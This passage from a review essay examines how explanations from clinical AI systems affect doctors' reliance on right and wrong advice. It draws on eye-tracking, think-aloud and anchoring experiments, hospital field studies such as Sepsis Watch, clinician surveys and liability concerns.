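None of the experiments shows that a written explanation made people better at rejecting wrong advice. Heat maps gave no clear protection in Jabbour and colleagues' trial either. The harm was clearest among lay people and students. Among the radiologists the effects were small in both columns, perhaps because they knew enough to judge a diagnosis without the text. Expertise is a reasonable explanation for much of the variation, but only Xu compared physicians with students on the same task, and that task was too hard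 for both groups, so the result is imprecise.

The experiments also don't show which feature of the text influenced people. As far as their reported designs show, none of the four included a placebo such as the empty explanation that Jacobs and colleagues gave to prescribers. A paragraph of the same length that only repeated the patient's details might have persuaded the students just as well. If so, better medical content would do little to make explanations safer.

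The wording could matter too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. If the model were told to state the strongest evidence against its own diagnosis, its explanations might affect readers differently, particularly those who would not think of that evidence themselves.

GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and o3 are all old models by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may be wrong less often, which would increase the average benefit of explanations if people kept responding to them in the same way. Khanna and colleagues expect that better writing will also make wrong advice more convincing, and this could offset the gain from fewer errors. Under the break-even formula, if the benefit stayed at 6.3 points but the harm rose from 4.9 to 20, the AI would have to be right 76 per cent of the time, instead of 44, before its explanations did more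 good than harm.

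## How explanations enter a clinician's reasoning

A doctor who follows wrong advice may have ignored the explanation, found it convincing, or decided that checking it would take too long. Most experiments so far record the same mistake in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Doctors who never read the explanation won't benefit from a better one, and extra time won't help those who have read it and believe it. Some researchers have therefore tried to observe clinicians' reasoning by tracking their eye movements, asking them to think aloud, or measuring how much their estimates change.

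### Where physicians look when the advice is unsafe

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) observed 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. After examining the patient and prescribing fluid and a vasopressor, the physician saw an AI's recommended doses on a large screen and could change the prescription. Four explanations appeared beside the doses: the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, the three most influential past cases, and a sentence about how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe.

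Eye-tracking glasses recorded the physicians' fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommended doses. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. If explanations help physicians reject bad advice, a physician who sees a strange dose should look at the explanation for a reason and refuse the dose after finding none.

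They also acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a modest difference. If 94 and 75 are averages for a single explanation, the four together would account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, which is not negligible. A more serious limitation is that each patient's explanations, including the list of important inputs, were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The experiment could show whether physicians turned to the explanations when something seemed wrong, but not whether an explanation that revealed the fault would have helped them.

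The physicians mostly recognised unsafe advice without needing an explanation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports on all 38 people who took part in the same experiment, half of whom had no usable eye-tracking data. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They would either stop the unsafe recommendation or ask for a senior opinion in 92 per cent of cases. They did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, but they may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and the unsafe advice was extreme. In one case the AI recommended far more vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, which a physician can reject by comparing it with her own prescription. More of them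 might have returned to the chart if the errors had been subtler.

Eye tracking also can't show how a person interpreted what she looked at, a limit that applied to the melanoma study too. But it does give a reason to doubt clinicians' own reports, because the physicians' ratings of each explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

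When clinicians think aloud, researchers can learn reasons that eye tracking doesn't show. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 American intensive-care clinicians to talk through their decisions about four real patients with sepsis. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, the system used in Nagendran's earlier prescribing experiment, retrained on newer records. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with a bare recommendation, one with a feature list, and one with a chart that compared five treatments by the AI's score and by how often earlier clinicians had chosen them. The researchers selected moments when the AI's advice differed from common practice.

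From the recordings, they identified four patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted a recommendation or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

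One clinician who negotiated did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first, adding the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Another agreed with the AI's recommendation to give fluids and was content to let it determine the amount. A study that recorded only "followed" or "rejected" would have missed both decisions. The patterns did not follow seniority, and both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians.

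The explanations did not seem to affect how often clinicians fully agreed with the AI. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42 per cent of the time with each display, compared with 33 per cent when they had not seen its advice, a difference of two decisions out of 24. Yet they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with a feature list than when it came alone.

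The recordings show how a feature list can affect a decision without increasing agreement. One clinician had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The list instead included blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, and he spent extra effort guessing why. Another rejected the advice because she could not see why a low urea level would favour fluids over vasopressors. But this list, like the one in Nagendran's prescribing experiment, explained only the patient's grouping, not the choice of treatment. The model had therefore never used the reason she objected to, though she may still have been right to reject the advice.

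Negotiation is close to a clinician weighing reasons herself, and Sivaraman and colleagues consider it the most appropriate of the four patterns. Nobody knew the right doses, so it is unknown whether negotiation led to better treatment. Following only part of a treatment plan may not bring a proportional share of its benefit. Speaking aloud may also have made the clinicians more deliberate than they would be on a ward. Eleven of them said they would want to examine the patient, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. They regarded this evidence as better than anything the AI had.

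### Anchoring on the model's number

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A clinician who sees a model's estimate first may start from it and adjust too little. Pathologists are a good group for studying this because they often estimate by eye the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Some DNA tests need at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may run the test on a sample with too little tumour and miss a mutation.

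In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate this share in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI system. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers described the influence of the advice as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate.

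An expert who first said 20 per cent, saw the AI's estimate of 40 per cent and then answered 30 per cent would have given the advice a weight w of 0.5 and crossed the 25 per cent threshold. The researchers let the two weights vary separately when fitting them to the experts' answers, so the weights need not add up to exactly 1.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
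| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight of expert's earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Times an expert gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI reduced the average error, but of the 67 times experts switched to its side of the 25 per cent threshold, 29 were correct and 38 were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 wrong switches as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, calculated from all 560 estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate when its advice was wrong must be higher.

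It is harder to tell whether the experts were anchoring. If two independent estimates are equally accurate, averaging them is the best policy, so a weight near 0.5 does not by itself show bias. The comparison also lacks a group that repeated the task without AI. An expert whose first estimate was much too low would probably give a higher one two weeks later anyway. Since the AI's figure is often closer to the truth, she would appear to have moved towards it even if she had never seen it. The countdown makes this problem worse, because hurried first estimates contain more random error.

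Rosbach and colleagues also used a second measure of reliance, which rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. They acknowledge that this measure ignores direction. An expert who went from 30 per cent to 20 after the AI suggested 50 would score 0.25 despite moving away from the advice. The increase under time pressure is plausible, but the experiment does not establish its size. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less, which is easier to explain as real resistance to advice.

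The experiment provides even less evidence about explanations. Whenever the AI gave an estimate, the screen also showed the cells it had detected and similar reference images. These may have increased the estimate's influence on the experts or helped them notice miscounted cells, but the experiment did not test the estimate alone for comparison.

### Confirmation by a plausible story

An explanation might also persuade by giving the clinician something to confirm. Mrs Hale's doctor reads that her patient may have a bowel leak, remembers her complaining of pain that afternoon, and feels that she has checked the advice. She has found one fact that fits, but pain is common two days after bowel surgery, with or without a leak.

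If the story persuades people, a sensible explanation should influence them more than a poor one. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which non-clinicians followed advice more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. Those participants may have taken any explanation as a sign that the advice was good. Clinicians seem to be more discerning. Jacobs and colleagues gave prescribers a placebo explanation, and it had no clear effect. In a small pilot by He and colleagues, insulin advice was less beneficial when the reasons were shuffled. The clinicians who objected to the urea level were also judging the explanation's content.

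The clinicians were comparing the explanation with their own understanding of sepsis, which tests whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. This comparison protects a clinician from advice with absurd reasons but offers little protection from wrong advice with sensible ones. It can also lead her to reject sound advice because a faithful explanation surprised her.

Clinicians may not notice this influence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues with radiologists. They were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, when explanations pointed to features of the image than when they showed prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware of the effect on their reliance and trust. Interviews about how doctors use explanations could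 therefore miss some of the explanations' effects.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort rather than a flaw in thinking, such as anchoring or confirmation bias. People weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they expect to gain by checking, so an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough.

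The researchers tested this on lay people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the 340 people in the main experiment also saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, where solving the maze alone took much more work than following the drawn path. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes as well.

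In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. A coloured path, for example, is easier to check than a written list of turns such as "left, up, right". Over-reliance also fell when participants earned more for correct answers. This would be hard to explain if people could not help deferring to a machine.

The theory can be reduced to a simple inequality. A person who wants to save effort will check the advice if

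(1 − p) × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the advice is right, d is the chance that checking exposes an error, L is what she would give up to avoid the mistake, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a doctor would gladly spend 30 minutes to avoid a particular mistake, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and a check exposes nine errors in ten. The check is then worth up to 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes. If the model were right 98 per cent of the time, it would be worth about half a minute. On this account, doctors will check less as models improve, and often reasonably.

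The mazes differ from medicine mainly in d. A path drawn through a wall proves that the advice is wrong, whereas a red patch on the lung or "lactate, 11 points" looks much the same whether or not the patient has sepsis. If d falls to 0.1, the doctor's check is worth 36 seconds, however quickly she can read the list. This may be why so many explanations in the earlier experiments failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice. An explanation would be more like the path drawn on the maze if it quoted the guideline behind a recommendation or named the test that would settle the question.

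The theory also fits the pathologists' apparent shift towards the AI under time pressure, since a countdown leaves less time for checking. But anchoring would produce the same shift. To tell the two apart, researchers could give hurried clinicians an error that takes one second to verify. A clinician who was only saving effort would catch it, while one anchored on the number might not.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

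One way to keep a clinician reasoning is to have her record a judgement before she sees the AI's answer, so that she has something of her own to compare it with. The physicians in the simulated ward had done this when they rejected dangerous doses. But that experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments the order made almost no difference to final accuracy.

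Kraft and colleagues varied both the explanation and the timing of the AI's help. Sleep specialists search overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that help diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Eight professionals scored recordings by hand, with an AI that only marked the arousals, and with a "transparent" version of the AI. The AI's marks were either visible from the start or added as a quality check after the person had finished scoring.

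The transparent version added a post-hoc explanation to the same kind of neural network, so it was not intrinsically interpretable. It showed which signals had contributed most to each detection, the AI's confidence, and the threshold for marking an arousal. Using it as a later check improved the detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30 per cent over the unexplained version. Checking afterwards also made the total count more accurate.

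This is the most encouraging result for combining an independent first judgement with an explanation, but it comes from eight scorers. The confidence display may have produced much of the improvement by directing them to doubtful events. The researchers also measured performance against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so a scorer who copied more of the AI's marks would tend to do better. Better performance on this measure does not show that the scorers became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

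The gains took time, since both the transparent version and the later check slowed scoring. Most participants preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. They still liked transparency, and seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy and opinion of the system. These outcomes should be measured together because one extra minute per patient adds half an hour to a clinic of 30 patients, and a doctor who is running late has less incentive to check the next explanation.

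### Forcing people to think

Recording an answer before seeing the advice is an example of cognitive forcing, a design that discourages users from simply accepting advice. Other such designs make the user wait for the advice or ask for it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using decisions about food in photographs. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Because they were not treating patients, the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for any particular hospital design.

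As with explanations, whether such a trade improves accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, over-reliance must fall by more than four points for every point that under-reliance rises. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, over-reliance must fall by more than 19 points. A hospital that cares only about current accuracy would therefore have little reason to force doctors to think when the model is very good. It might still do so to preserve their ability to judge cases themselves, but justifying that would require evidence about skill over time.

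Forcing can also burden clinicians who don't need it. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, clinicians rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale with the chart of alternative treatments than without AI. The chart always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. The extra effort sometimes helped clinicians who negotiated think of an option they had neglected. Those who ignored the AI spent time on advice that never changed their plan, and some became less confident in that plan.

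### Evidence for and against each possibility

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes removing the recommendation. The system would instead show evidence for and against each hypothesis and leave the clinician to reach a conclusion, so the clinician could not simply accept an answer without reading the evidence. For Mrs Hale, the system would list the raised lactate and fast breathing as evidence for sepsis and the normal blood pressure as evidence against it. It would also show that fever and a fast pulse are common after surgery, but that surgery alone explains the lactate less well.

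The proposal addresses anchoring and confirmation directly, but the screen takes more effort to read. The evidence must also be accurate, and the doctor will still miss a diagnosis that neither they nor the system has thought of. Listing alternatives is not enough on its own. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's five possible diagnoses followed its wrong first choice more often than those who saw a single answer, although the list was ranked and so still included a recommendation. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, one clinician abandoned vasopressors because a chart showed that few others had used them in similar patients. Three of his colleagues worried that novices would copy common mistakes in the same way.

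*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes an experiment with medical students and clinicians in Milan. Participants diagnose five cases with a single AI recommendation and its explanation, then five with two competing diagnoses, each supported by a persuasive argument. Both arguments come from one system for some participants and from two opposing systems for others. The paper reports no results because data collection was still under way. Since all participants use the single recommendation first, any improvement on the later cases could come from practice rather than from the competing arguments.

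Besides accuracy and confidence, the experiment measures "sense of agency" with 22 statements about how far the system steered the participants, whether the decisions felt like their own and how responsible they felt for them. This comes closer to measuring clinicians' autonomy of judgement than most earlier measures do, but it still records a feeling. A doctor persuaded by a good argument for the wrong diagnosis may sincerely agree that the decision was entirely her own.

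## Hospital field studies and clinicians' own accounts

Field studies record how clinicians use an AI system alongside the rest of their work, including what they do when they doubt its advice. Interviews and surveys cover things that observers rarely see, such as pressure from employers and fear of lawsuits, but they record only what clinicians say.

### Radiologists and three tools that gave no reasons

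Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, report on ten months of observation at a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they spent over 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had its own AI tool, and none gave reasons for its results. The radiologists formed an opinion first, then looked at the AI's result and decided what to write in the report. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologists' first opinion in most cases.

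| Department | What the AI showed | What radiologists usually did when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer on CT scans) | Circles around suspected nodules | Investigated each circle and often revised their opinion |
| Breast (cancer on mammograms) | Shapes marking suspected cancers | Glanced at the marks and kept their opinion |
| Children's (bone age on hand X-rays) | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" | Looked at the X-ray again and kept their opinion |

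The chest radiologists checked each spot the AI had circled by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. When the AI circled three spots that one radiologist had not reported, he rejected one and added the other two. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work "AI interrogation", although the radiologists never found out why the tool had circled a spot. They weighed the evidence themselves to determine whether it was a nodule, which is what they needed to know for the patient.

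They also came to depend on the tool. When the AI's results failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She wrote her report without the AI, but reluctantly.

The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. If the AI had added one mark to each of 100 mammograms, spending half a minute on each mark would have added 50 minutes to the day. Many marks fell on scars or on calcium deposits that had not changed for years, and the radiologists had often already judged these areas harmless. Dismissing such marks quickly may have been good judgement, but Lebovitz and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the patients' long-term outcomes.

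To estimate bone age, radiologists compare a child's hand X-ray with a textbook that has one reference picture for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which is more precise than the textbook allows. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the AI estimated close to 10. She went back to the X-ray and the book, found nothing new and kept her estimate. She had a single X-ray to examine, unlike the chest radiologists, who had hundreds of image slices to search.

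Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to investigate an AI's answer when it can settle a real doubt, when they have time, and when their images contain enough detail. This fits the theory, from the maze experiments, that people check advice when checking takes little effort and is likely to expose an error. But the departments differed in all three respects, so the study cannot show which mattered most.

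The bone-age tool's software could have produced heat maps of the areas that influenced each result, but the hospital had not installed them. The radiologists wanted this information. Two of them argued about whether the tool was using the wrist bones, and one said they might not agree with that approach. A faithful map could have settled the argument and given them a reason to discount some results. But it would not have shown whether this boy's fingers looked more like those of an 8-year-old or a 10-year-old.

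Lebovitz and colleagues say that professionals who do not investigate an AI's answers either ignore them or accept them blindly. In the cases they describe from the breast and children's departments, professionals mostly ignored the answers, so if the AI was often right, the problem there was under-reliance. For bone age, under-reliance may have mattered little, because published tests had found that the tool agreed with radiologists on "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95 per cent of cases, and two estimates can differ by a year and still lead to the same verdict.

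### Sepsis alerts by telephone

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that they had helped to build and evaluate at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. An earlier alert system had failed. For some high-risk patients it had produced more than 100 pop-up messages a day, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. With Sepsis Watch, which the hospital first used in its emergency department, a nurse passed on the AI's warnings.

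1. Every hour, the model calculated a sepsis risk score for each adult patient.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched an iPad that listed patients with a score above 60 per cent in red and those who already met the criteria for sepsis in black.
3. The nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about everyone in either group.
4. The physician decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If she said no, the nurse moved the patient to a list of screened cases. If she said yes, the nurse tracked the patient until the recommended treatment was complete.

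Nobody in this chain saw the reasons behind the model's risk scores, and the physicians did not see the screen at all. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study with the nurses and emergency physicians, the team replaced the exact risk score with three coloured categories to make the display easier to take in.

Sendak and colleagues gave explanations a low priority because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, and because regulations promote the same treatment whatever the cause. They tried to earn trust in other ways. They tested the model on Duke's own records against the methods other hospitals used, and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. Two nurses helped design the screen. Four clinical experts used the system during a three-month silent period before the launch, and a committee of doctors, nurses and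 managers met monthly to deal with complaints. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled partly on drug labels, gave the model's accuracy, warned against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and stated that the model gave no rationale for its scores.

The case is good evidence that a hospital can bring an unexplained model into routine use. It is weaker evidence that clinicians do not need reasons, because the nurse could give some over the phone. A physician who doubted an alert could ask her about the patient's blood pressure or appearance. She could not say what had raised the score, but she could answer questions about the patient, as could the blood specialist whom Dr Parker might phone.

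False alarms may also have kept the physicians alert. When the team set the threshold at 60 per cent, only about 20 per cent of the model's high-risk warnings were correct. A score of 60 per cent therefore did not mean a 60 per cent chance of sepsis, and the coloured categories help to prevent that misreading. Physicians who know that about four in five warnings are false have good reason to think about each one. Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later. They base this on usage patterns and an anthropologist's interviews and observations, not on a count of how often physicians treated patients who did not have sepsis.

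*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) examines clinicians' experiences with another sepsis system, TREWS, and attributes adoption to clinicians and machine working as a team. This agrees with the emphasis at Duke on staff roles, but people with an interest in the systems took part in both studies. Duke's model was already licensed to a company, Cohere Med, and Henry and colleagues list another company, Bayesian Health, among their affiliations. Adoption is also different from good judgement, since clinicians can readily adopt a system and then follow its mistakes.

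### Why a field study cannot isolate an explanation

If patients at Duke received better treatment after the launch, the cause could have been the model, the phone calls, the training or the nurses who tracked each step of care. A hospital that introduced the same system with explanations could not tell what the explanations had added. Researchers also know which advice is wrong in an experiment, but not on a ward. For example, nobody knew how many of the marks that the breast radiologists dismissed were early cancers.

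A randomised field trial could solve the first problem. Suppose a hospital kept the nurse, the phone call and the training the same, but showed reasons beside the alerts on a randomly chosen half of its shifts. If each group had 1,000 alerts and the error rate was the same as at Duke, about 800 alerts in each group would be false alarms. If physicians started treatment after 240 of the false alarms shown without reasons (30 per cent) and 200 of those shown with reasons (25 per cent), the difference would probably not be due to chance, as long as decisions made on the same shift were not too similar.

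The trial would still need to identify the false alarms. If a patient receives antibiotics early and never develops sepsis, the antibiotics may have prevented it, or the patient may not have needed them. The pneumonia records had the same problem, since good treatment made asthma look harmless. Independent experts could review each case without knowing which screen the physician had seen, but Sendak and colleagues note that experts often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis.

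### What clinicians ask for

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units and showed them a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists three factors behind each prediction. For one patient, two explanation methods produced different lists. The top factor on one list matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but no factor on the other list did.

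The clinicians were not very concerned about such conflicts as long as the alert was accurate. This is sensible when the alert is known to be right, as it was in every case they saw. A doctor on a ward does not know whether the alert is right when she reads the list, and she may be reading it to find out. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most for establishing trust and become less important as users gain experience. This is plausible, but the participants were predicting how their needs would change. None was using an AI-driven tool of this kind at work; eleven had used only simpler decision support, and three had used no computerised support.

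Some physicians with first-hand experience seem equally relaxed. Grosser and four co-authors interviewed seven doctors from two German hospitals who had used an AI system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis. All seven said that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers, and most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy. Only a few thought it important for physicians to understand how the system reaches its conclusions. The interviews were short (median 21 minutes), and the researchers had worked on the same antibiotic project, which may have discouraged criticism.

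In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked staff, patients and students at Geneva University Hospitals to define what transparency should mean. A panel that began with 31 people, including 11 health professionals, took part in six workshops. They proposed and ranked possible requirements, then rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five roles, from a public chatbot to a system that recommends treatment. They wanted more transparency for roles in which the AI intervened more deeply in care.

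Eighty-four per cent of participants considered human review of automated decisions critical, more than any other requirement. This requirement is mainly about who has authority over decisions, and a hospital could meet it without explaining any output. Bjelogrlic and colleagues then briefed the panel for up to 20 minutes on how explanation methods work and where they fail, but the ratings did not change substantially. Perhaps participants cared more about the safeguard than the method, or the briefing was too short. Human review protects patients only if the reviewer catches mistakes, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that reviewers reliably will.

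### Surveys of trust and lost skills

The *Nature* news article *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians in a US survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The article does not name the survey, but the figures match Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). For that report, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels between 11 and 14 March 2026.

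Wolters Kluwer calls the survey nationally representative, though people who join online panels may be unusually comfortable with technology. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points for doctors and 7 for nurses, so the gap between the two groups may be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer also benefits if clinicians worry about unchecked AI, because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that the report lists among the trusted databases clinicians use to check AI answers.

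Other surveys suggest that the size of the worry depends on the question.

| Survey | Question or wording | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Wolters Kluwer | Concerned about deskilling | 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses |
| Physician survey reported by eMarketer | At least mildly apprehensive about loss of skill | 88% |
| The same survey | Very or somewhat concerned about the skills of today's trainees | 70% |
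| Clinician survey reported by Diagnostic Imaging | Concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skill | 39% |

The second and third rows come from eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, and the last comes from the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. "At least mildly apprehensive" includes people who have barely thought about it, which may be why its figure is the highest. None of these figures measures skill, because doctors can worry about losing an ability they still have or lose one without noticing.

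The surveys also concern AI in general more than explained predictions. The Ipsos questions about use at work covered generative AI, which includes chatbots and programs that draft notes. For *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed others, and found that current systems mostly handle documentation and summaries. These tools can influence a doctor's judgement before any recommendation appears. If an AI summary of Mrs Hale's notes leaves out that her pain has worsened since the afternoon, even a careful doctor will reason from incomplete evidence, and an explanation of the sepsis score would not reveal the omission.

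### Comparing answers with behaviour

Clinicians' accounts of how they use AI sound more careful than the behaviour recorded in experiments. The left column below comes from the Wolters Kluwer survey and the right from experiments described earlier.

| What clinicians say | What experiments recorded |
|---|---|
| 77% verify AI output, mostly against trusted databases or cited sources | In a simulated ward, physicians did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice |
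| 73% are somewhat or very confident that they can recognise a valid answer without an outside source | Radiologists who could read GPT-4's reasoning followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses |
| About half want AI to have to show detailed reasoning | Written explanations did not make any group clearly better at rejecting wrong advice |

The comparison is rough because the two columns describe different people and tools, and because the physicians in the simulated ward rejected most of the unsafe doses anyway. Two of the earlier experiments are more informative because they recorded both what the same people said and what they did. In the eye-tracking study, physicians' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how much they had looked at them. In the pilot experiment, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they reported trusting them less.

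Many clinicians who report limited trust in AI use it anyway. Wyanoke Group's *New Study Finds AI Adoption Accelerating Among Health Care Providers* (2026) reports a survey of more than 600 US health professionals, in which 81 per cent had moderate to very low trust in AI for professional use. Yet 70 per cent used it in their practice, and nearly half of those users relied on it for decision support. Their use may be consistent with their limited trust if they check everything the AI produces, but the survey cannot show whether they do.

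Clinicians cannot accurately report their own over-reliance, even if they are honest, because they would have to know which advice was wrong. Suppose a doctor receives 200 recommendations in a month and 20 are wrong. She notices 8 of the errors and accepts the other 12. As far as she knows, she caught every mistake. She will say in a survey that she can recognise bad advice, although her over-reliance rate is 60 per cent (12 of 20). Better feedback about patients' outcomes would correct her impression, but emergency doctors often never learn what happened to a patient after the shift.

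Interviews are better for learning what clinicians believe about their situation, including what they think will happen to them if they disagree with a machine. These beliefs affect clinicians' decisions even when the beliefs are mistaken.

### Employers and the fear of liability

Employers often introduce AI without asking the people who will use it. Pearson (2026), in *As AI becomes integral to nursing*, reports a survey of nurses by Incredible Health, a recruitment company. One in five said that AI tools appear in their work without notice or explanation, and 8 per cent said their employer involves frontline staff in choosing the tools. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 27 per cent of clinicians knew of a published policy on generative AI at their workplace. Of those, 22 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all clinicians surveyed, said the policy set out which responsibilities were the clinician's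 and which were the tool's. The other clinicians surveyed may have the authority to overrule an AI without knowing it.

Some of the German physicians expected that if AI reduced costs, hospitals and insurers would press doctors to follow it. One imagined that insurers "would likely advocate for listening to AI". Lebovitz and colleagues found that AI made diagnosis slower in all three departments, although vendors promise efficiency. A manager who had believed that promise might allow less time for each patient, and doctors would then have to read the AI's explanation, along with everything else, in three minutes.

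At Duke, the main outside pressure came from the government. Since 2015, American hospitals have had to report how fully they comply with a standard sepsis treatment protocol, which involves dozens of steps within six hours. Sendak and colleagues designed most of Sepsis Watch to help staff complete those steps. The physician could rule out sepsis, but once she confirmed it, a nurse followed up until the protocol was complete. This may well be good for patients, but it leaves the physician less discretion over treatment, and an explanation of the risk score would not restore that discretion.

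Physicians also worry about being sued. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) asked ten physicians to imagine prescribing a drug dose with help from an AI system. The interviewers asked about possible mistakes without mentioning the law, so that participants would raise legal worries themselves. The physicians regarded their own clinical judgement as the best protection for patients and themselves, but feared that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision on a busy ward. They were unsure how to document their use of the system and how to warn others of its errors.

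Doctors already practise "defensive medicine", ordering extra tests or referring patients elsewhere mainly to reduce their legal risk. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that doctors often misjudge this risk, and that changes in the law barely alter their perception of it. They also write that a physician who expects blame for ignoring an AI may be reluctant to use her own judgement, while one who expects blame whatever she does may disregard the AI altogether.

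A simple calculation shows how the first fear works. Suppose Dr Parker thinks there is a probability w that PE-TER's recommendation is wrong for her patient, and that the wrong treatment would do equal harm, H, whichever way she errs. If she cared only about the patient, she would override the system whenever w was above one half. Now add a personal cost K if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong, and a smaller cost k if she follows it and turns out to be wrong. She will override it only if

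w > (H + K) / (2H + K + k).

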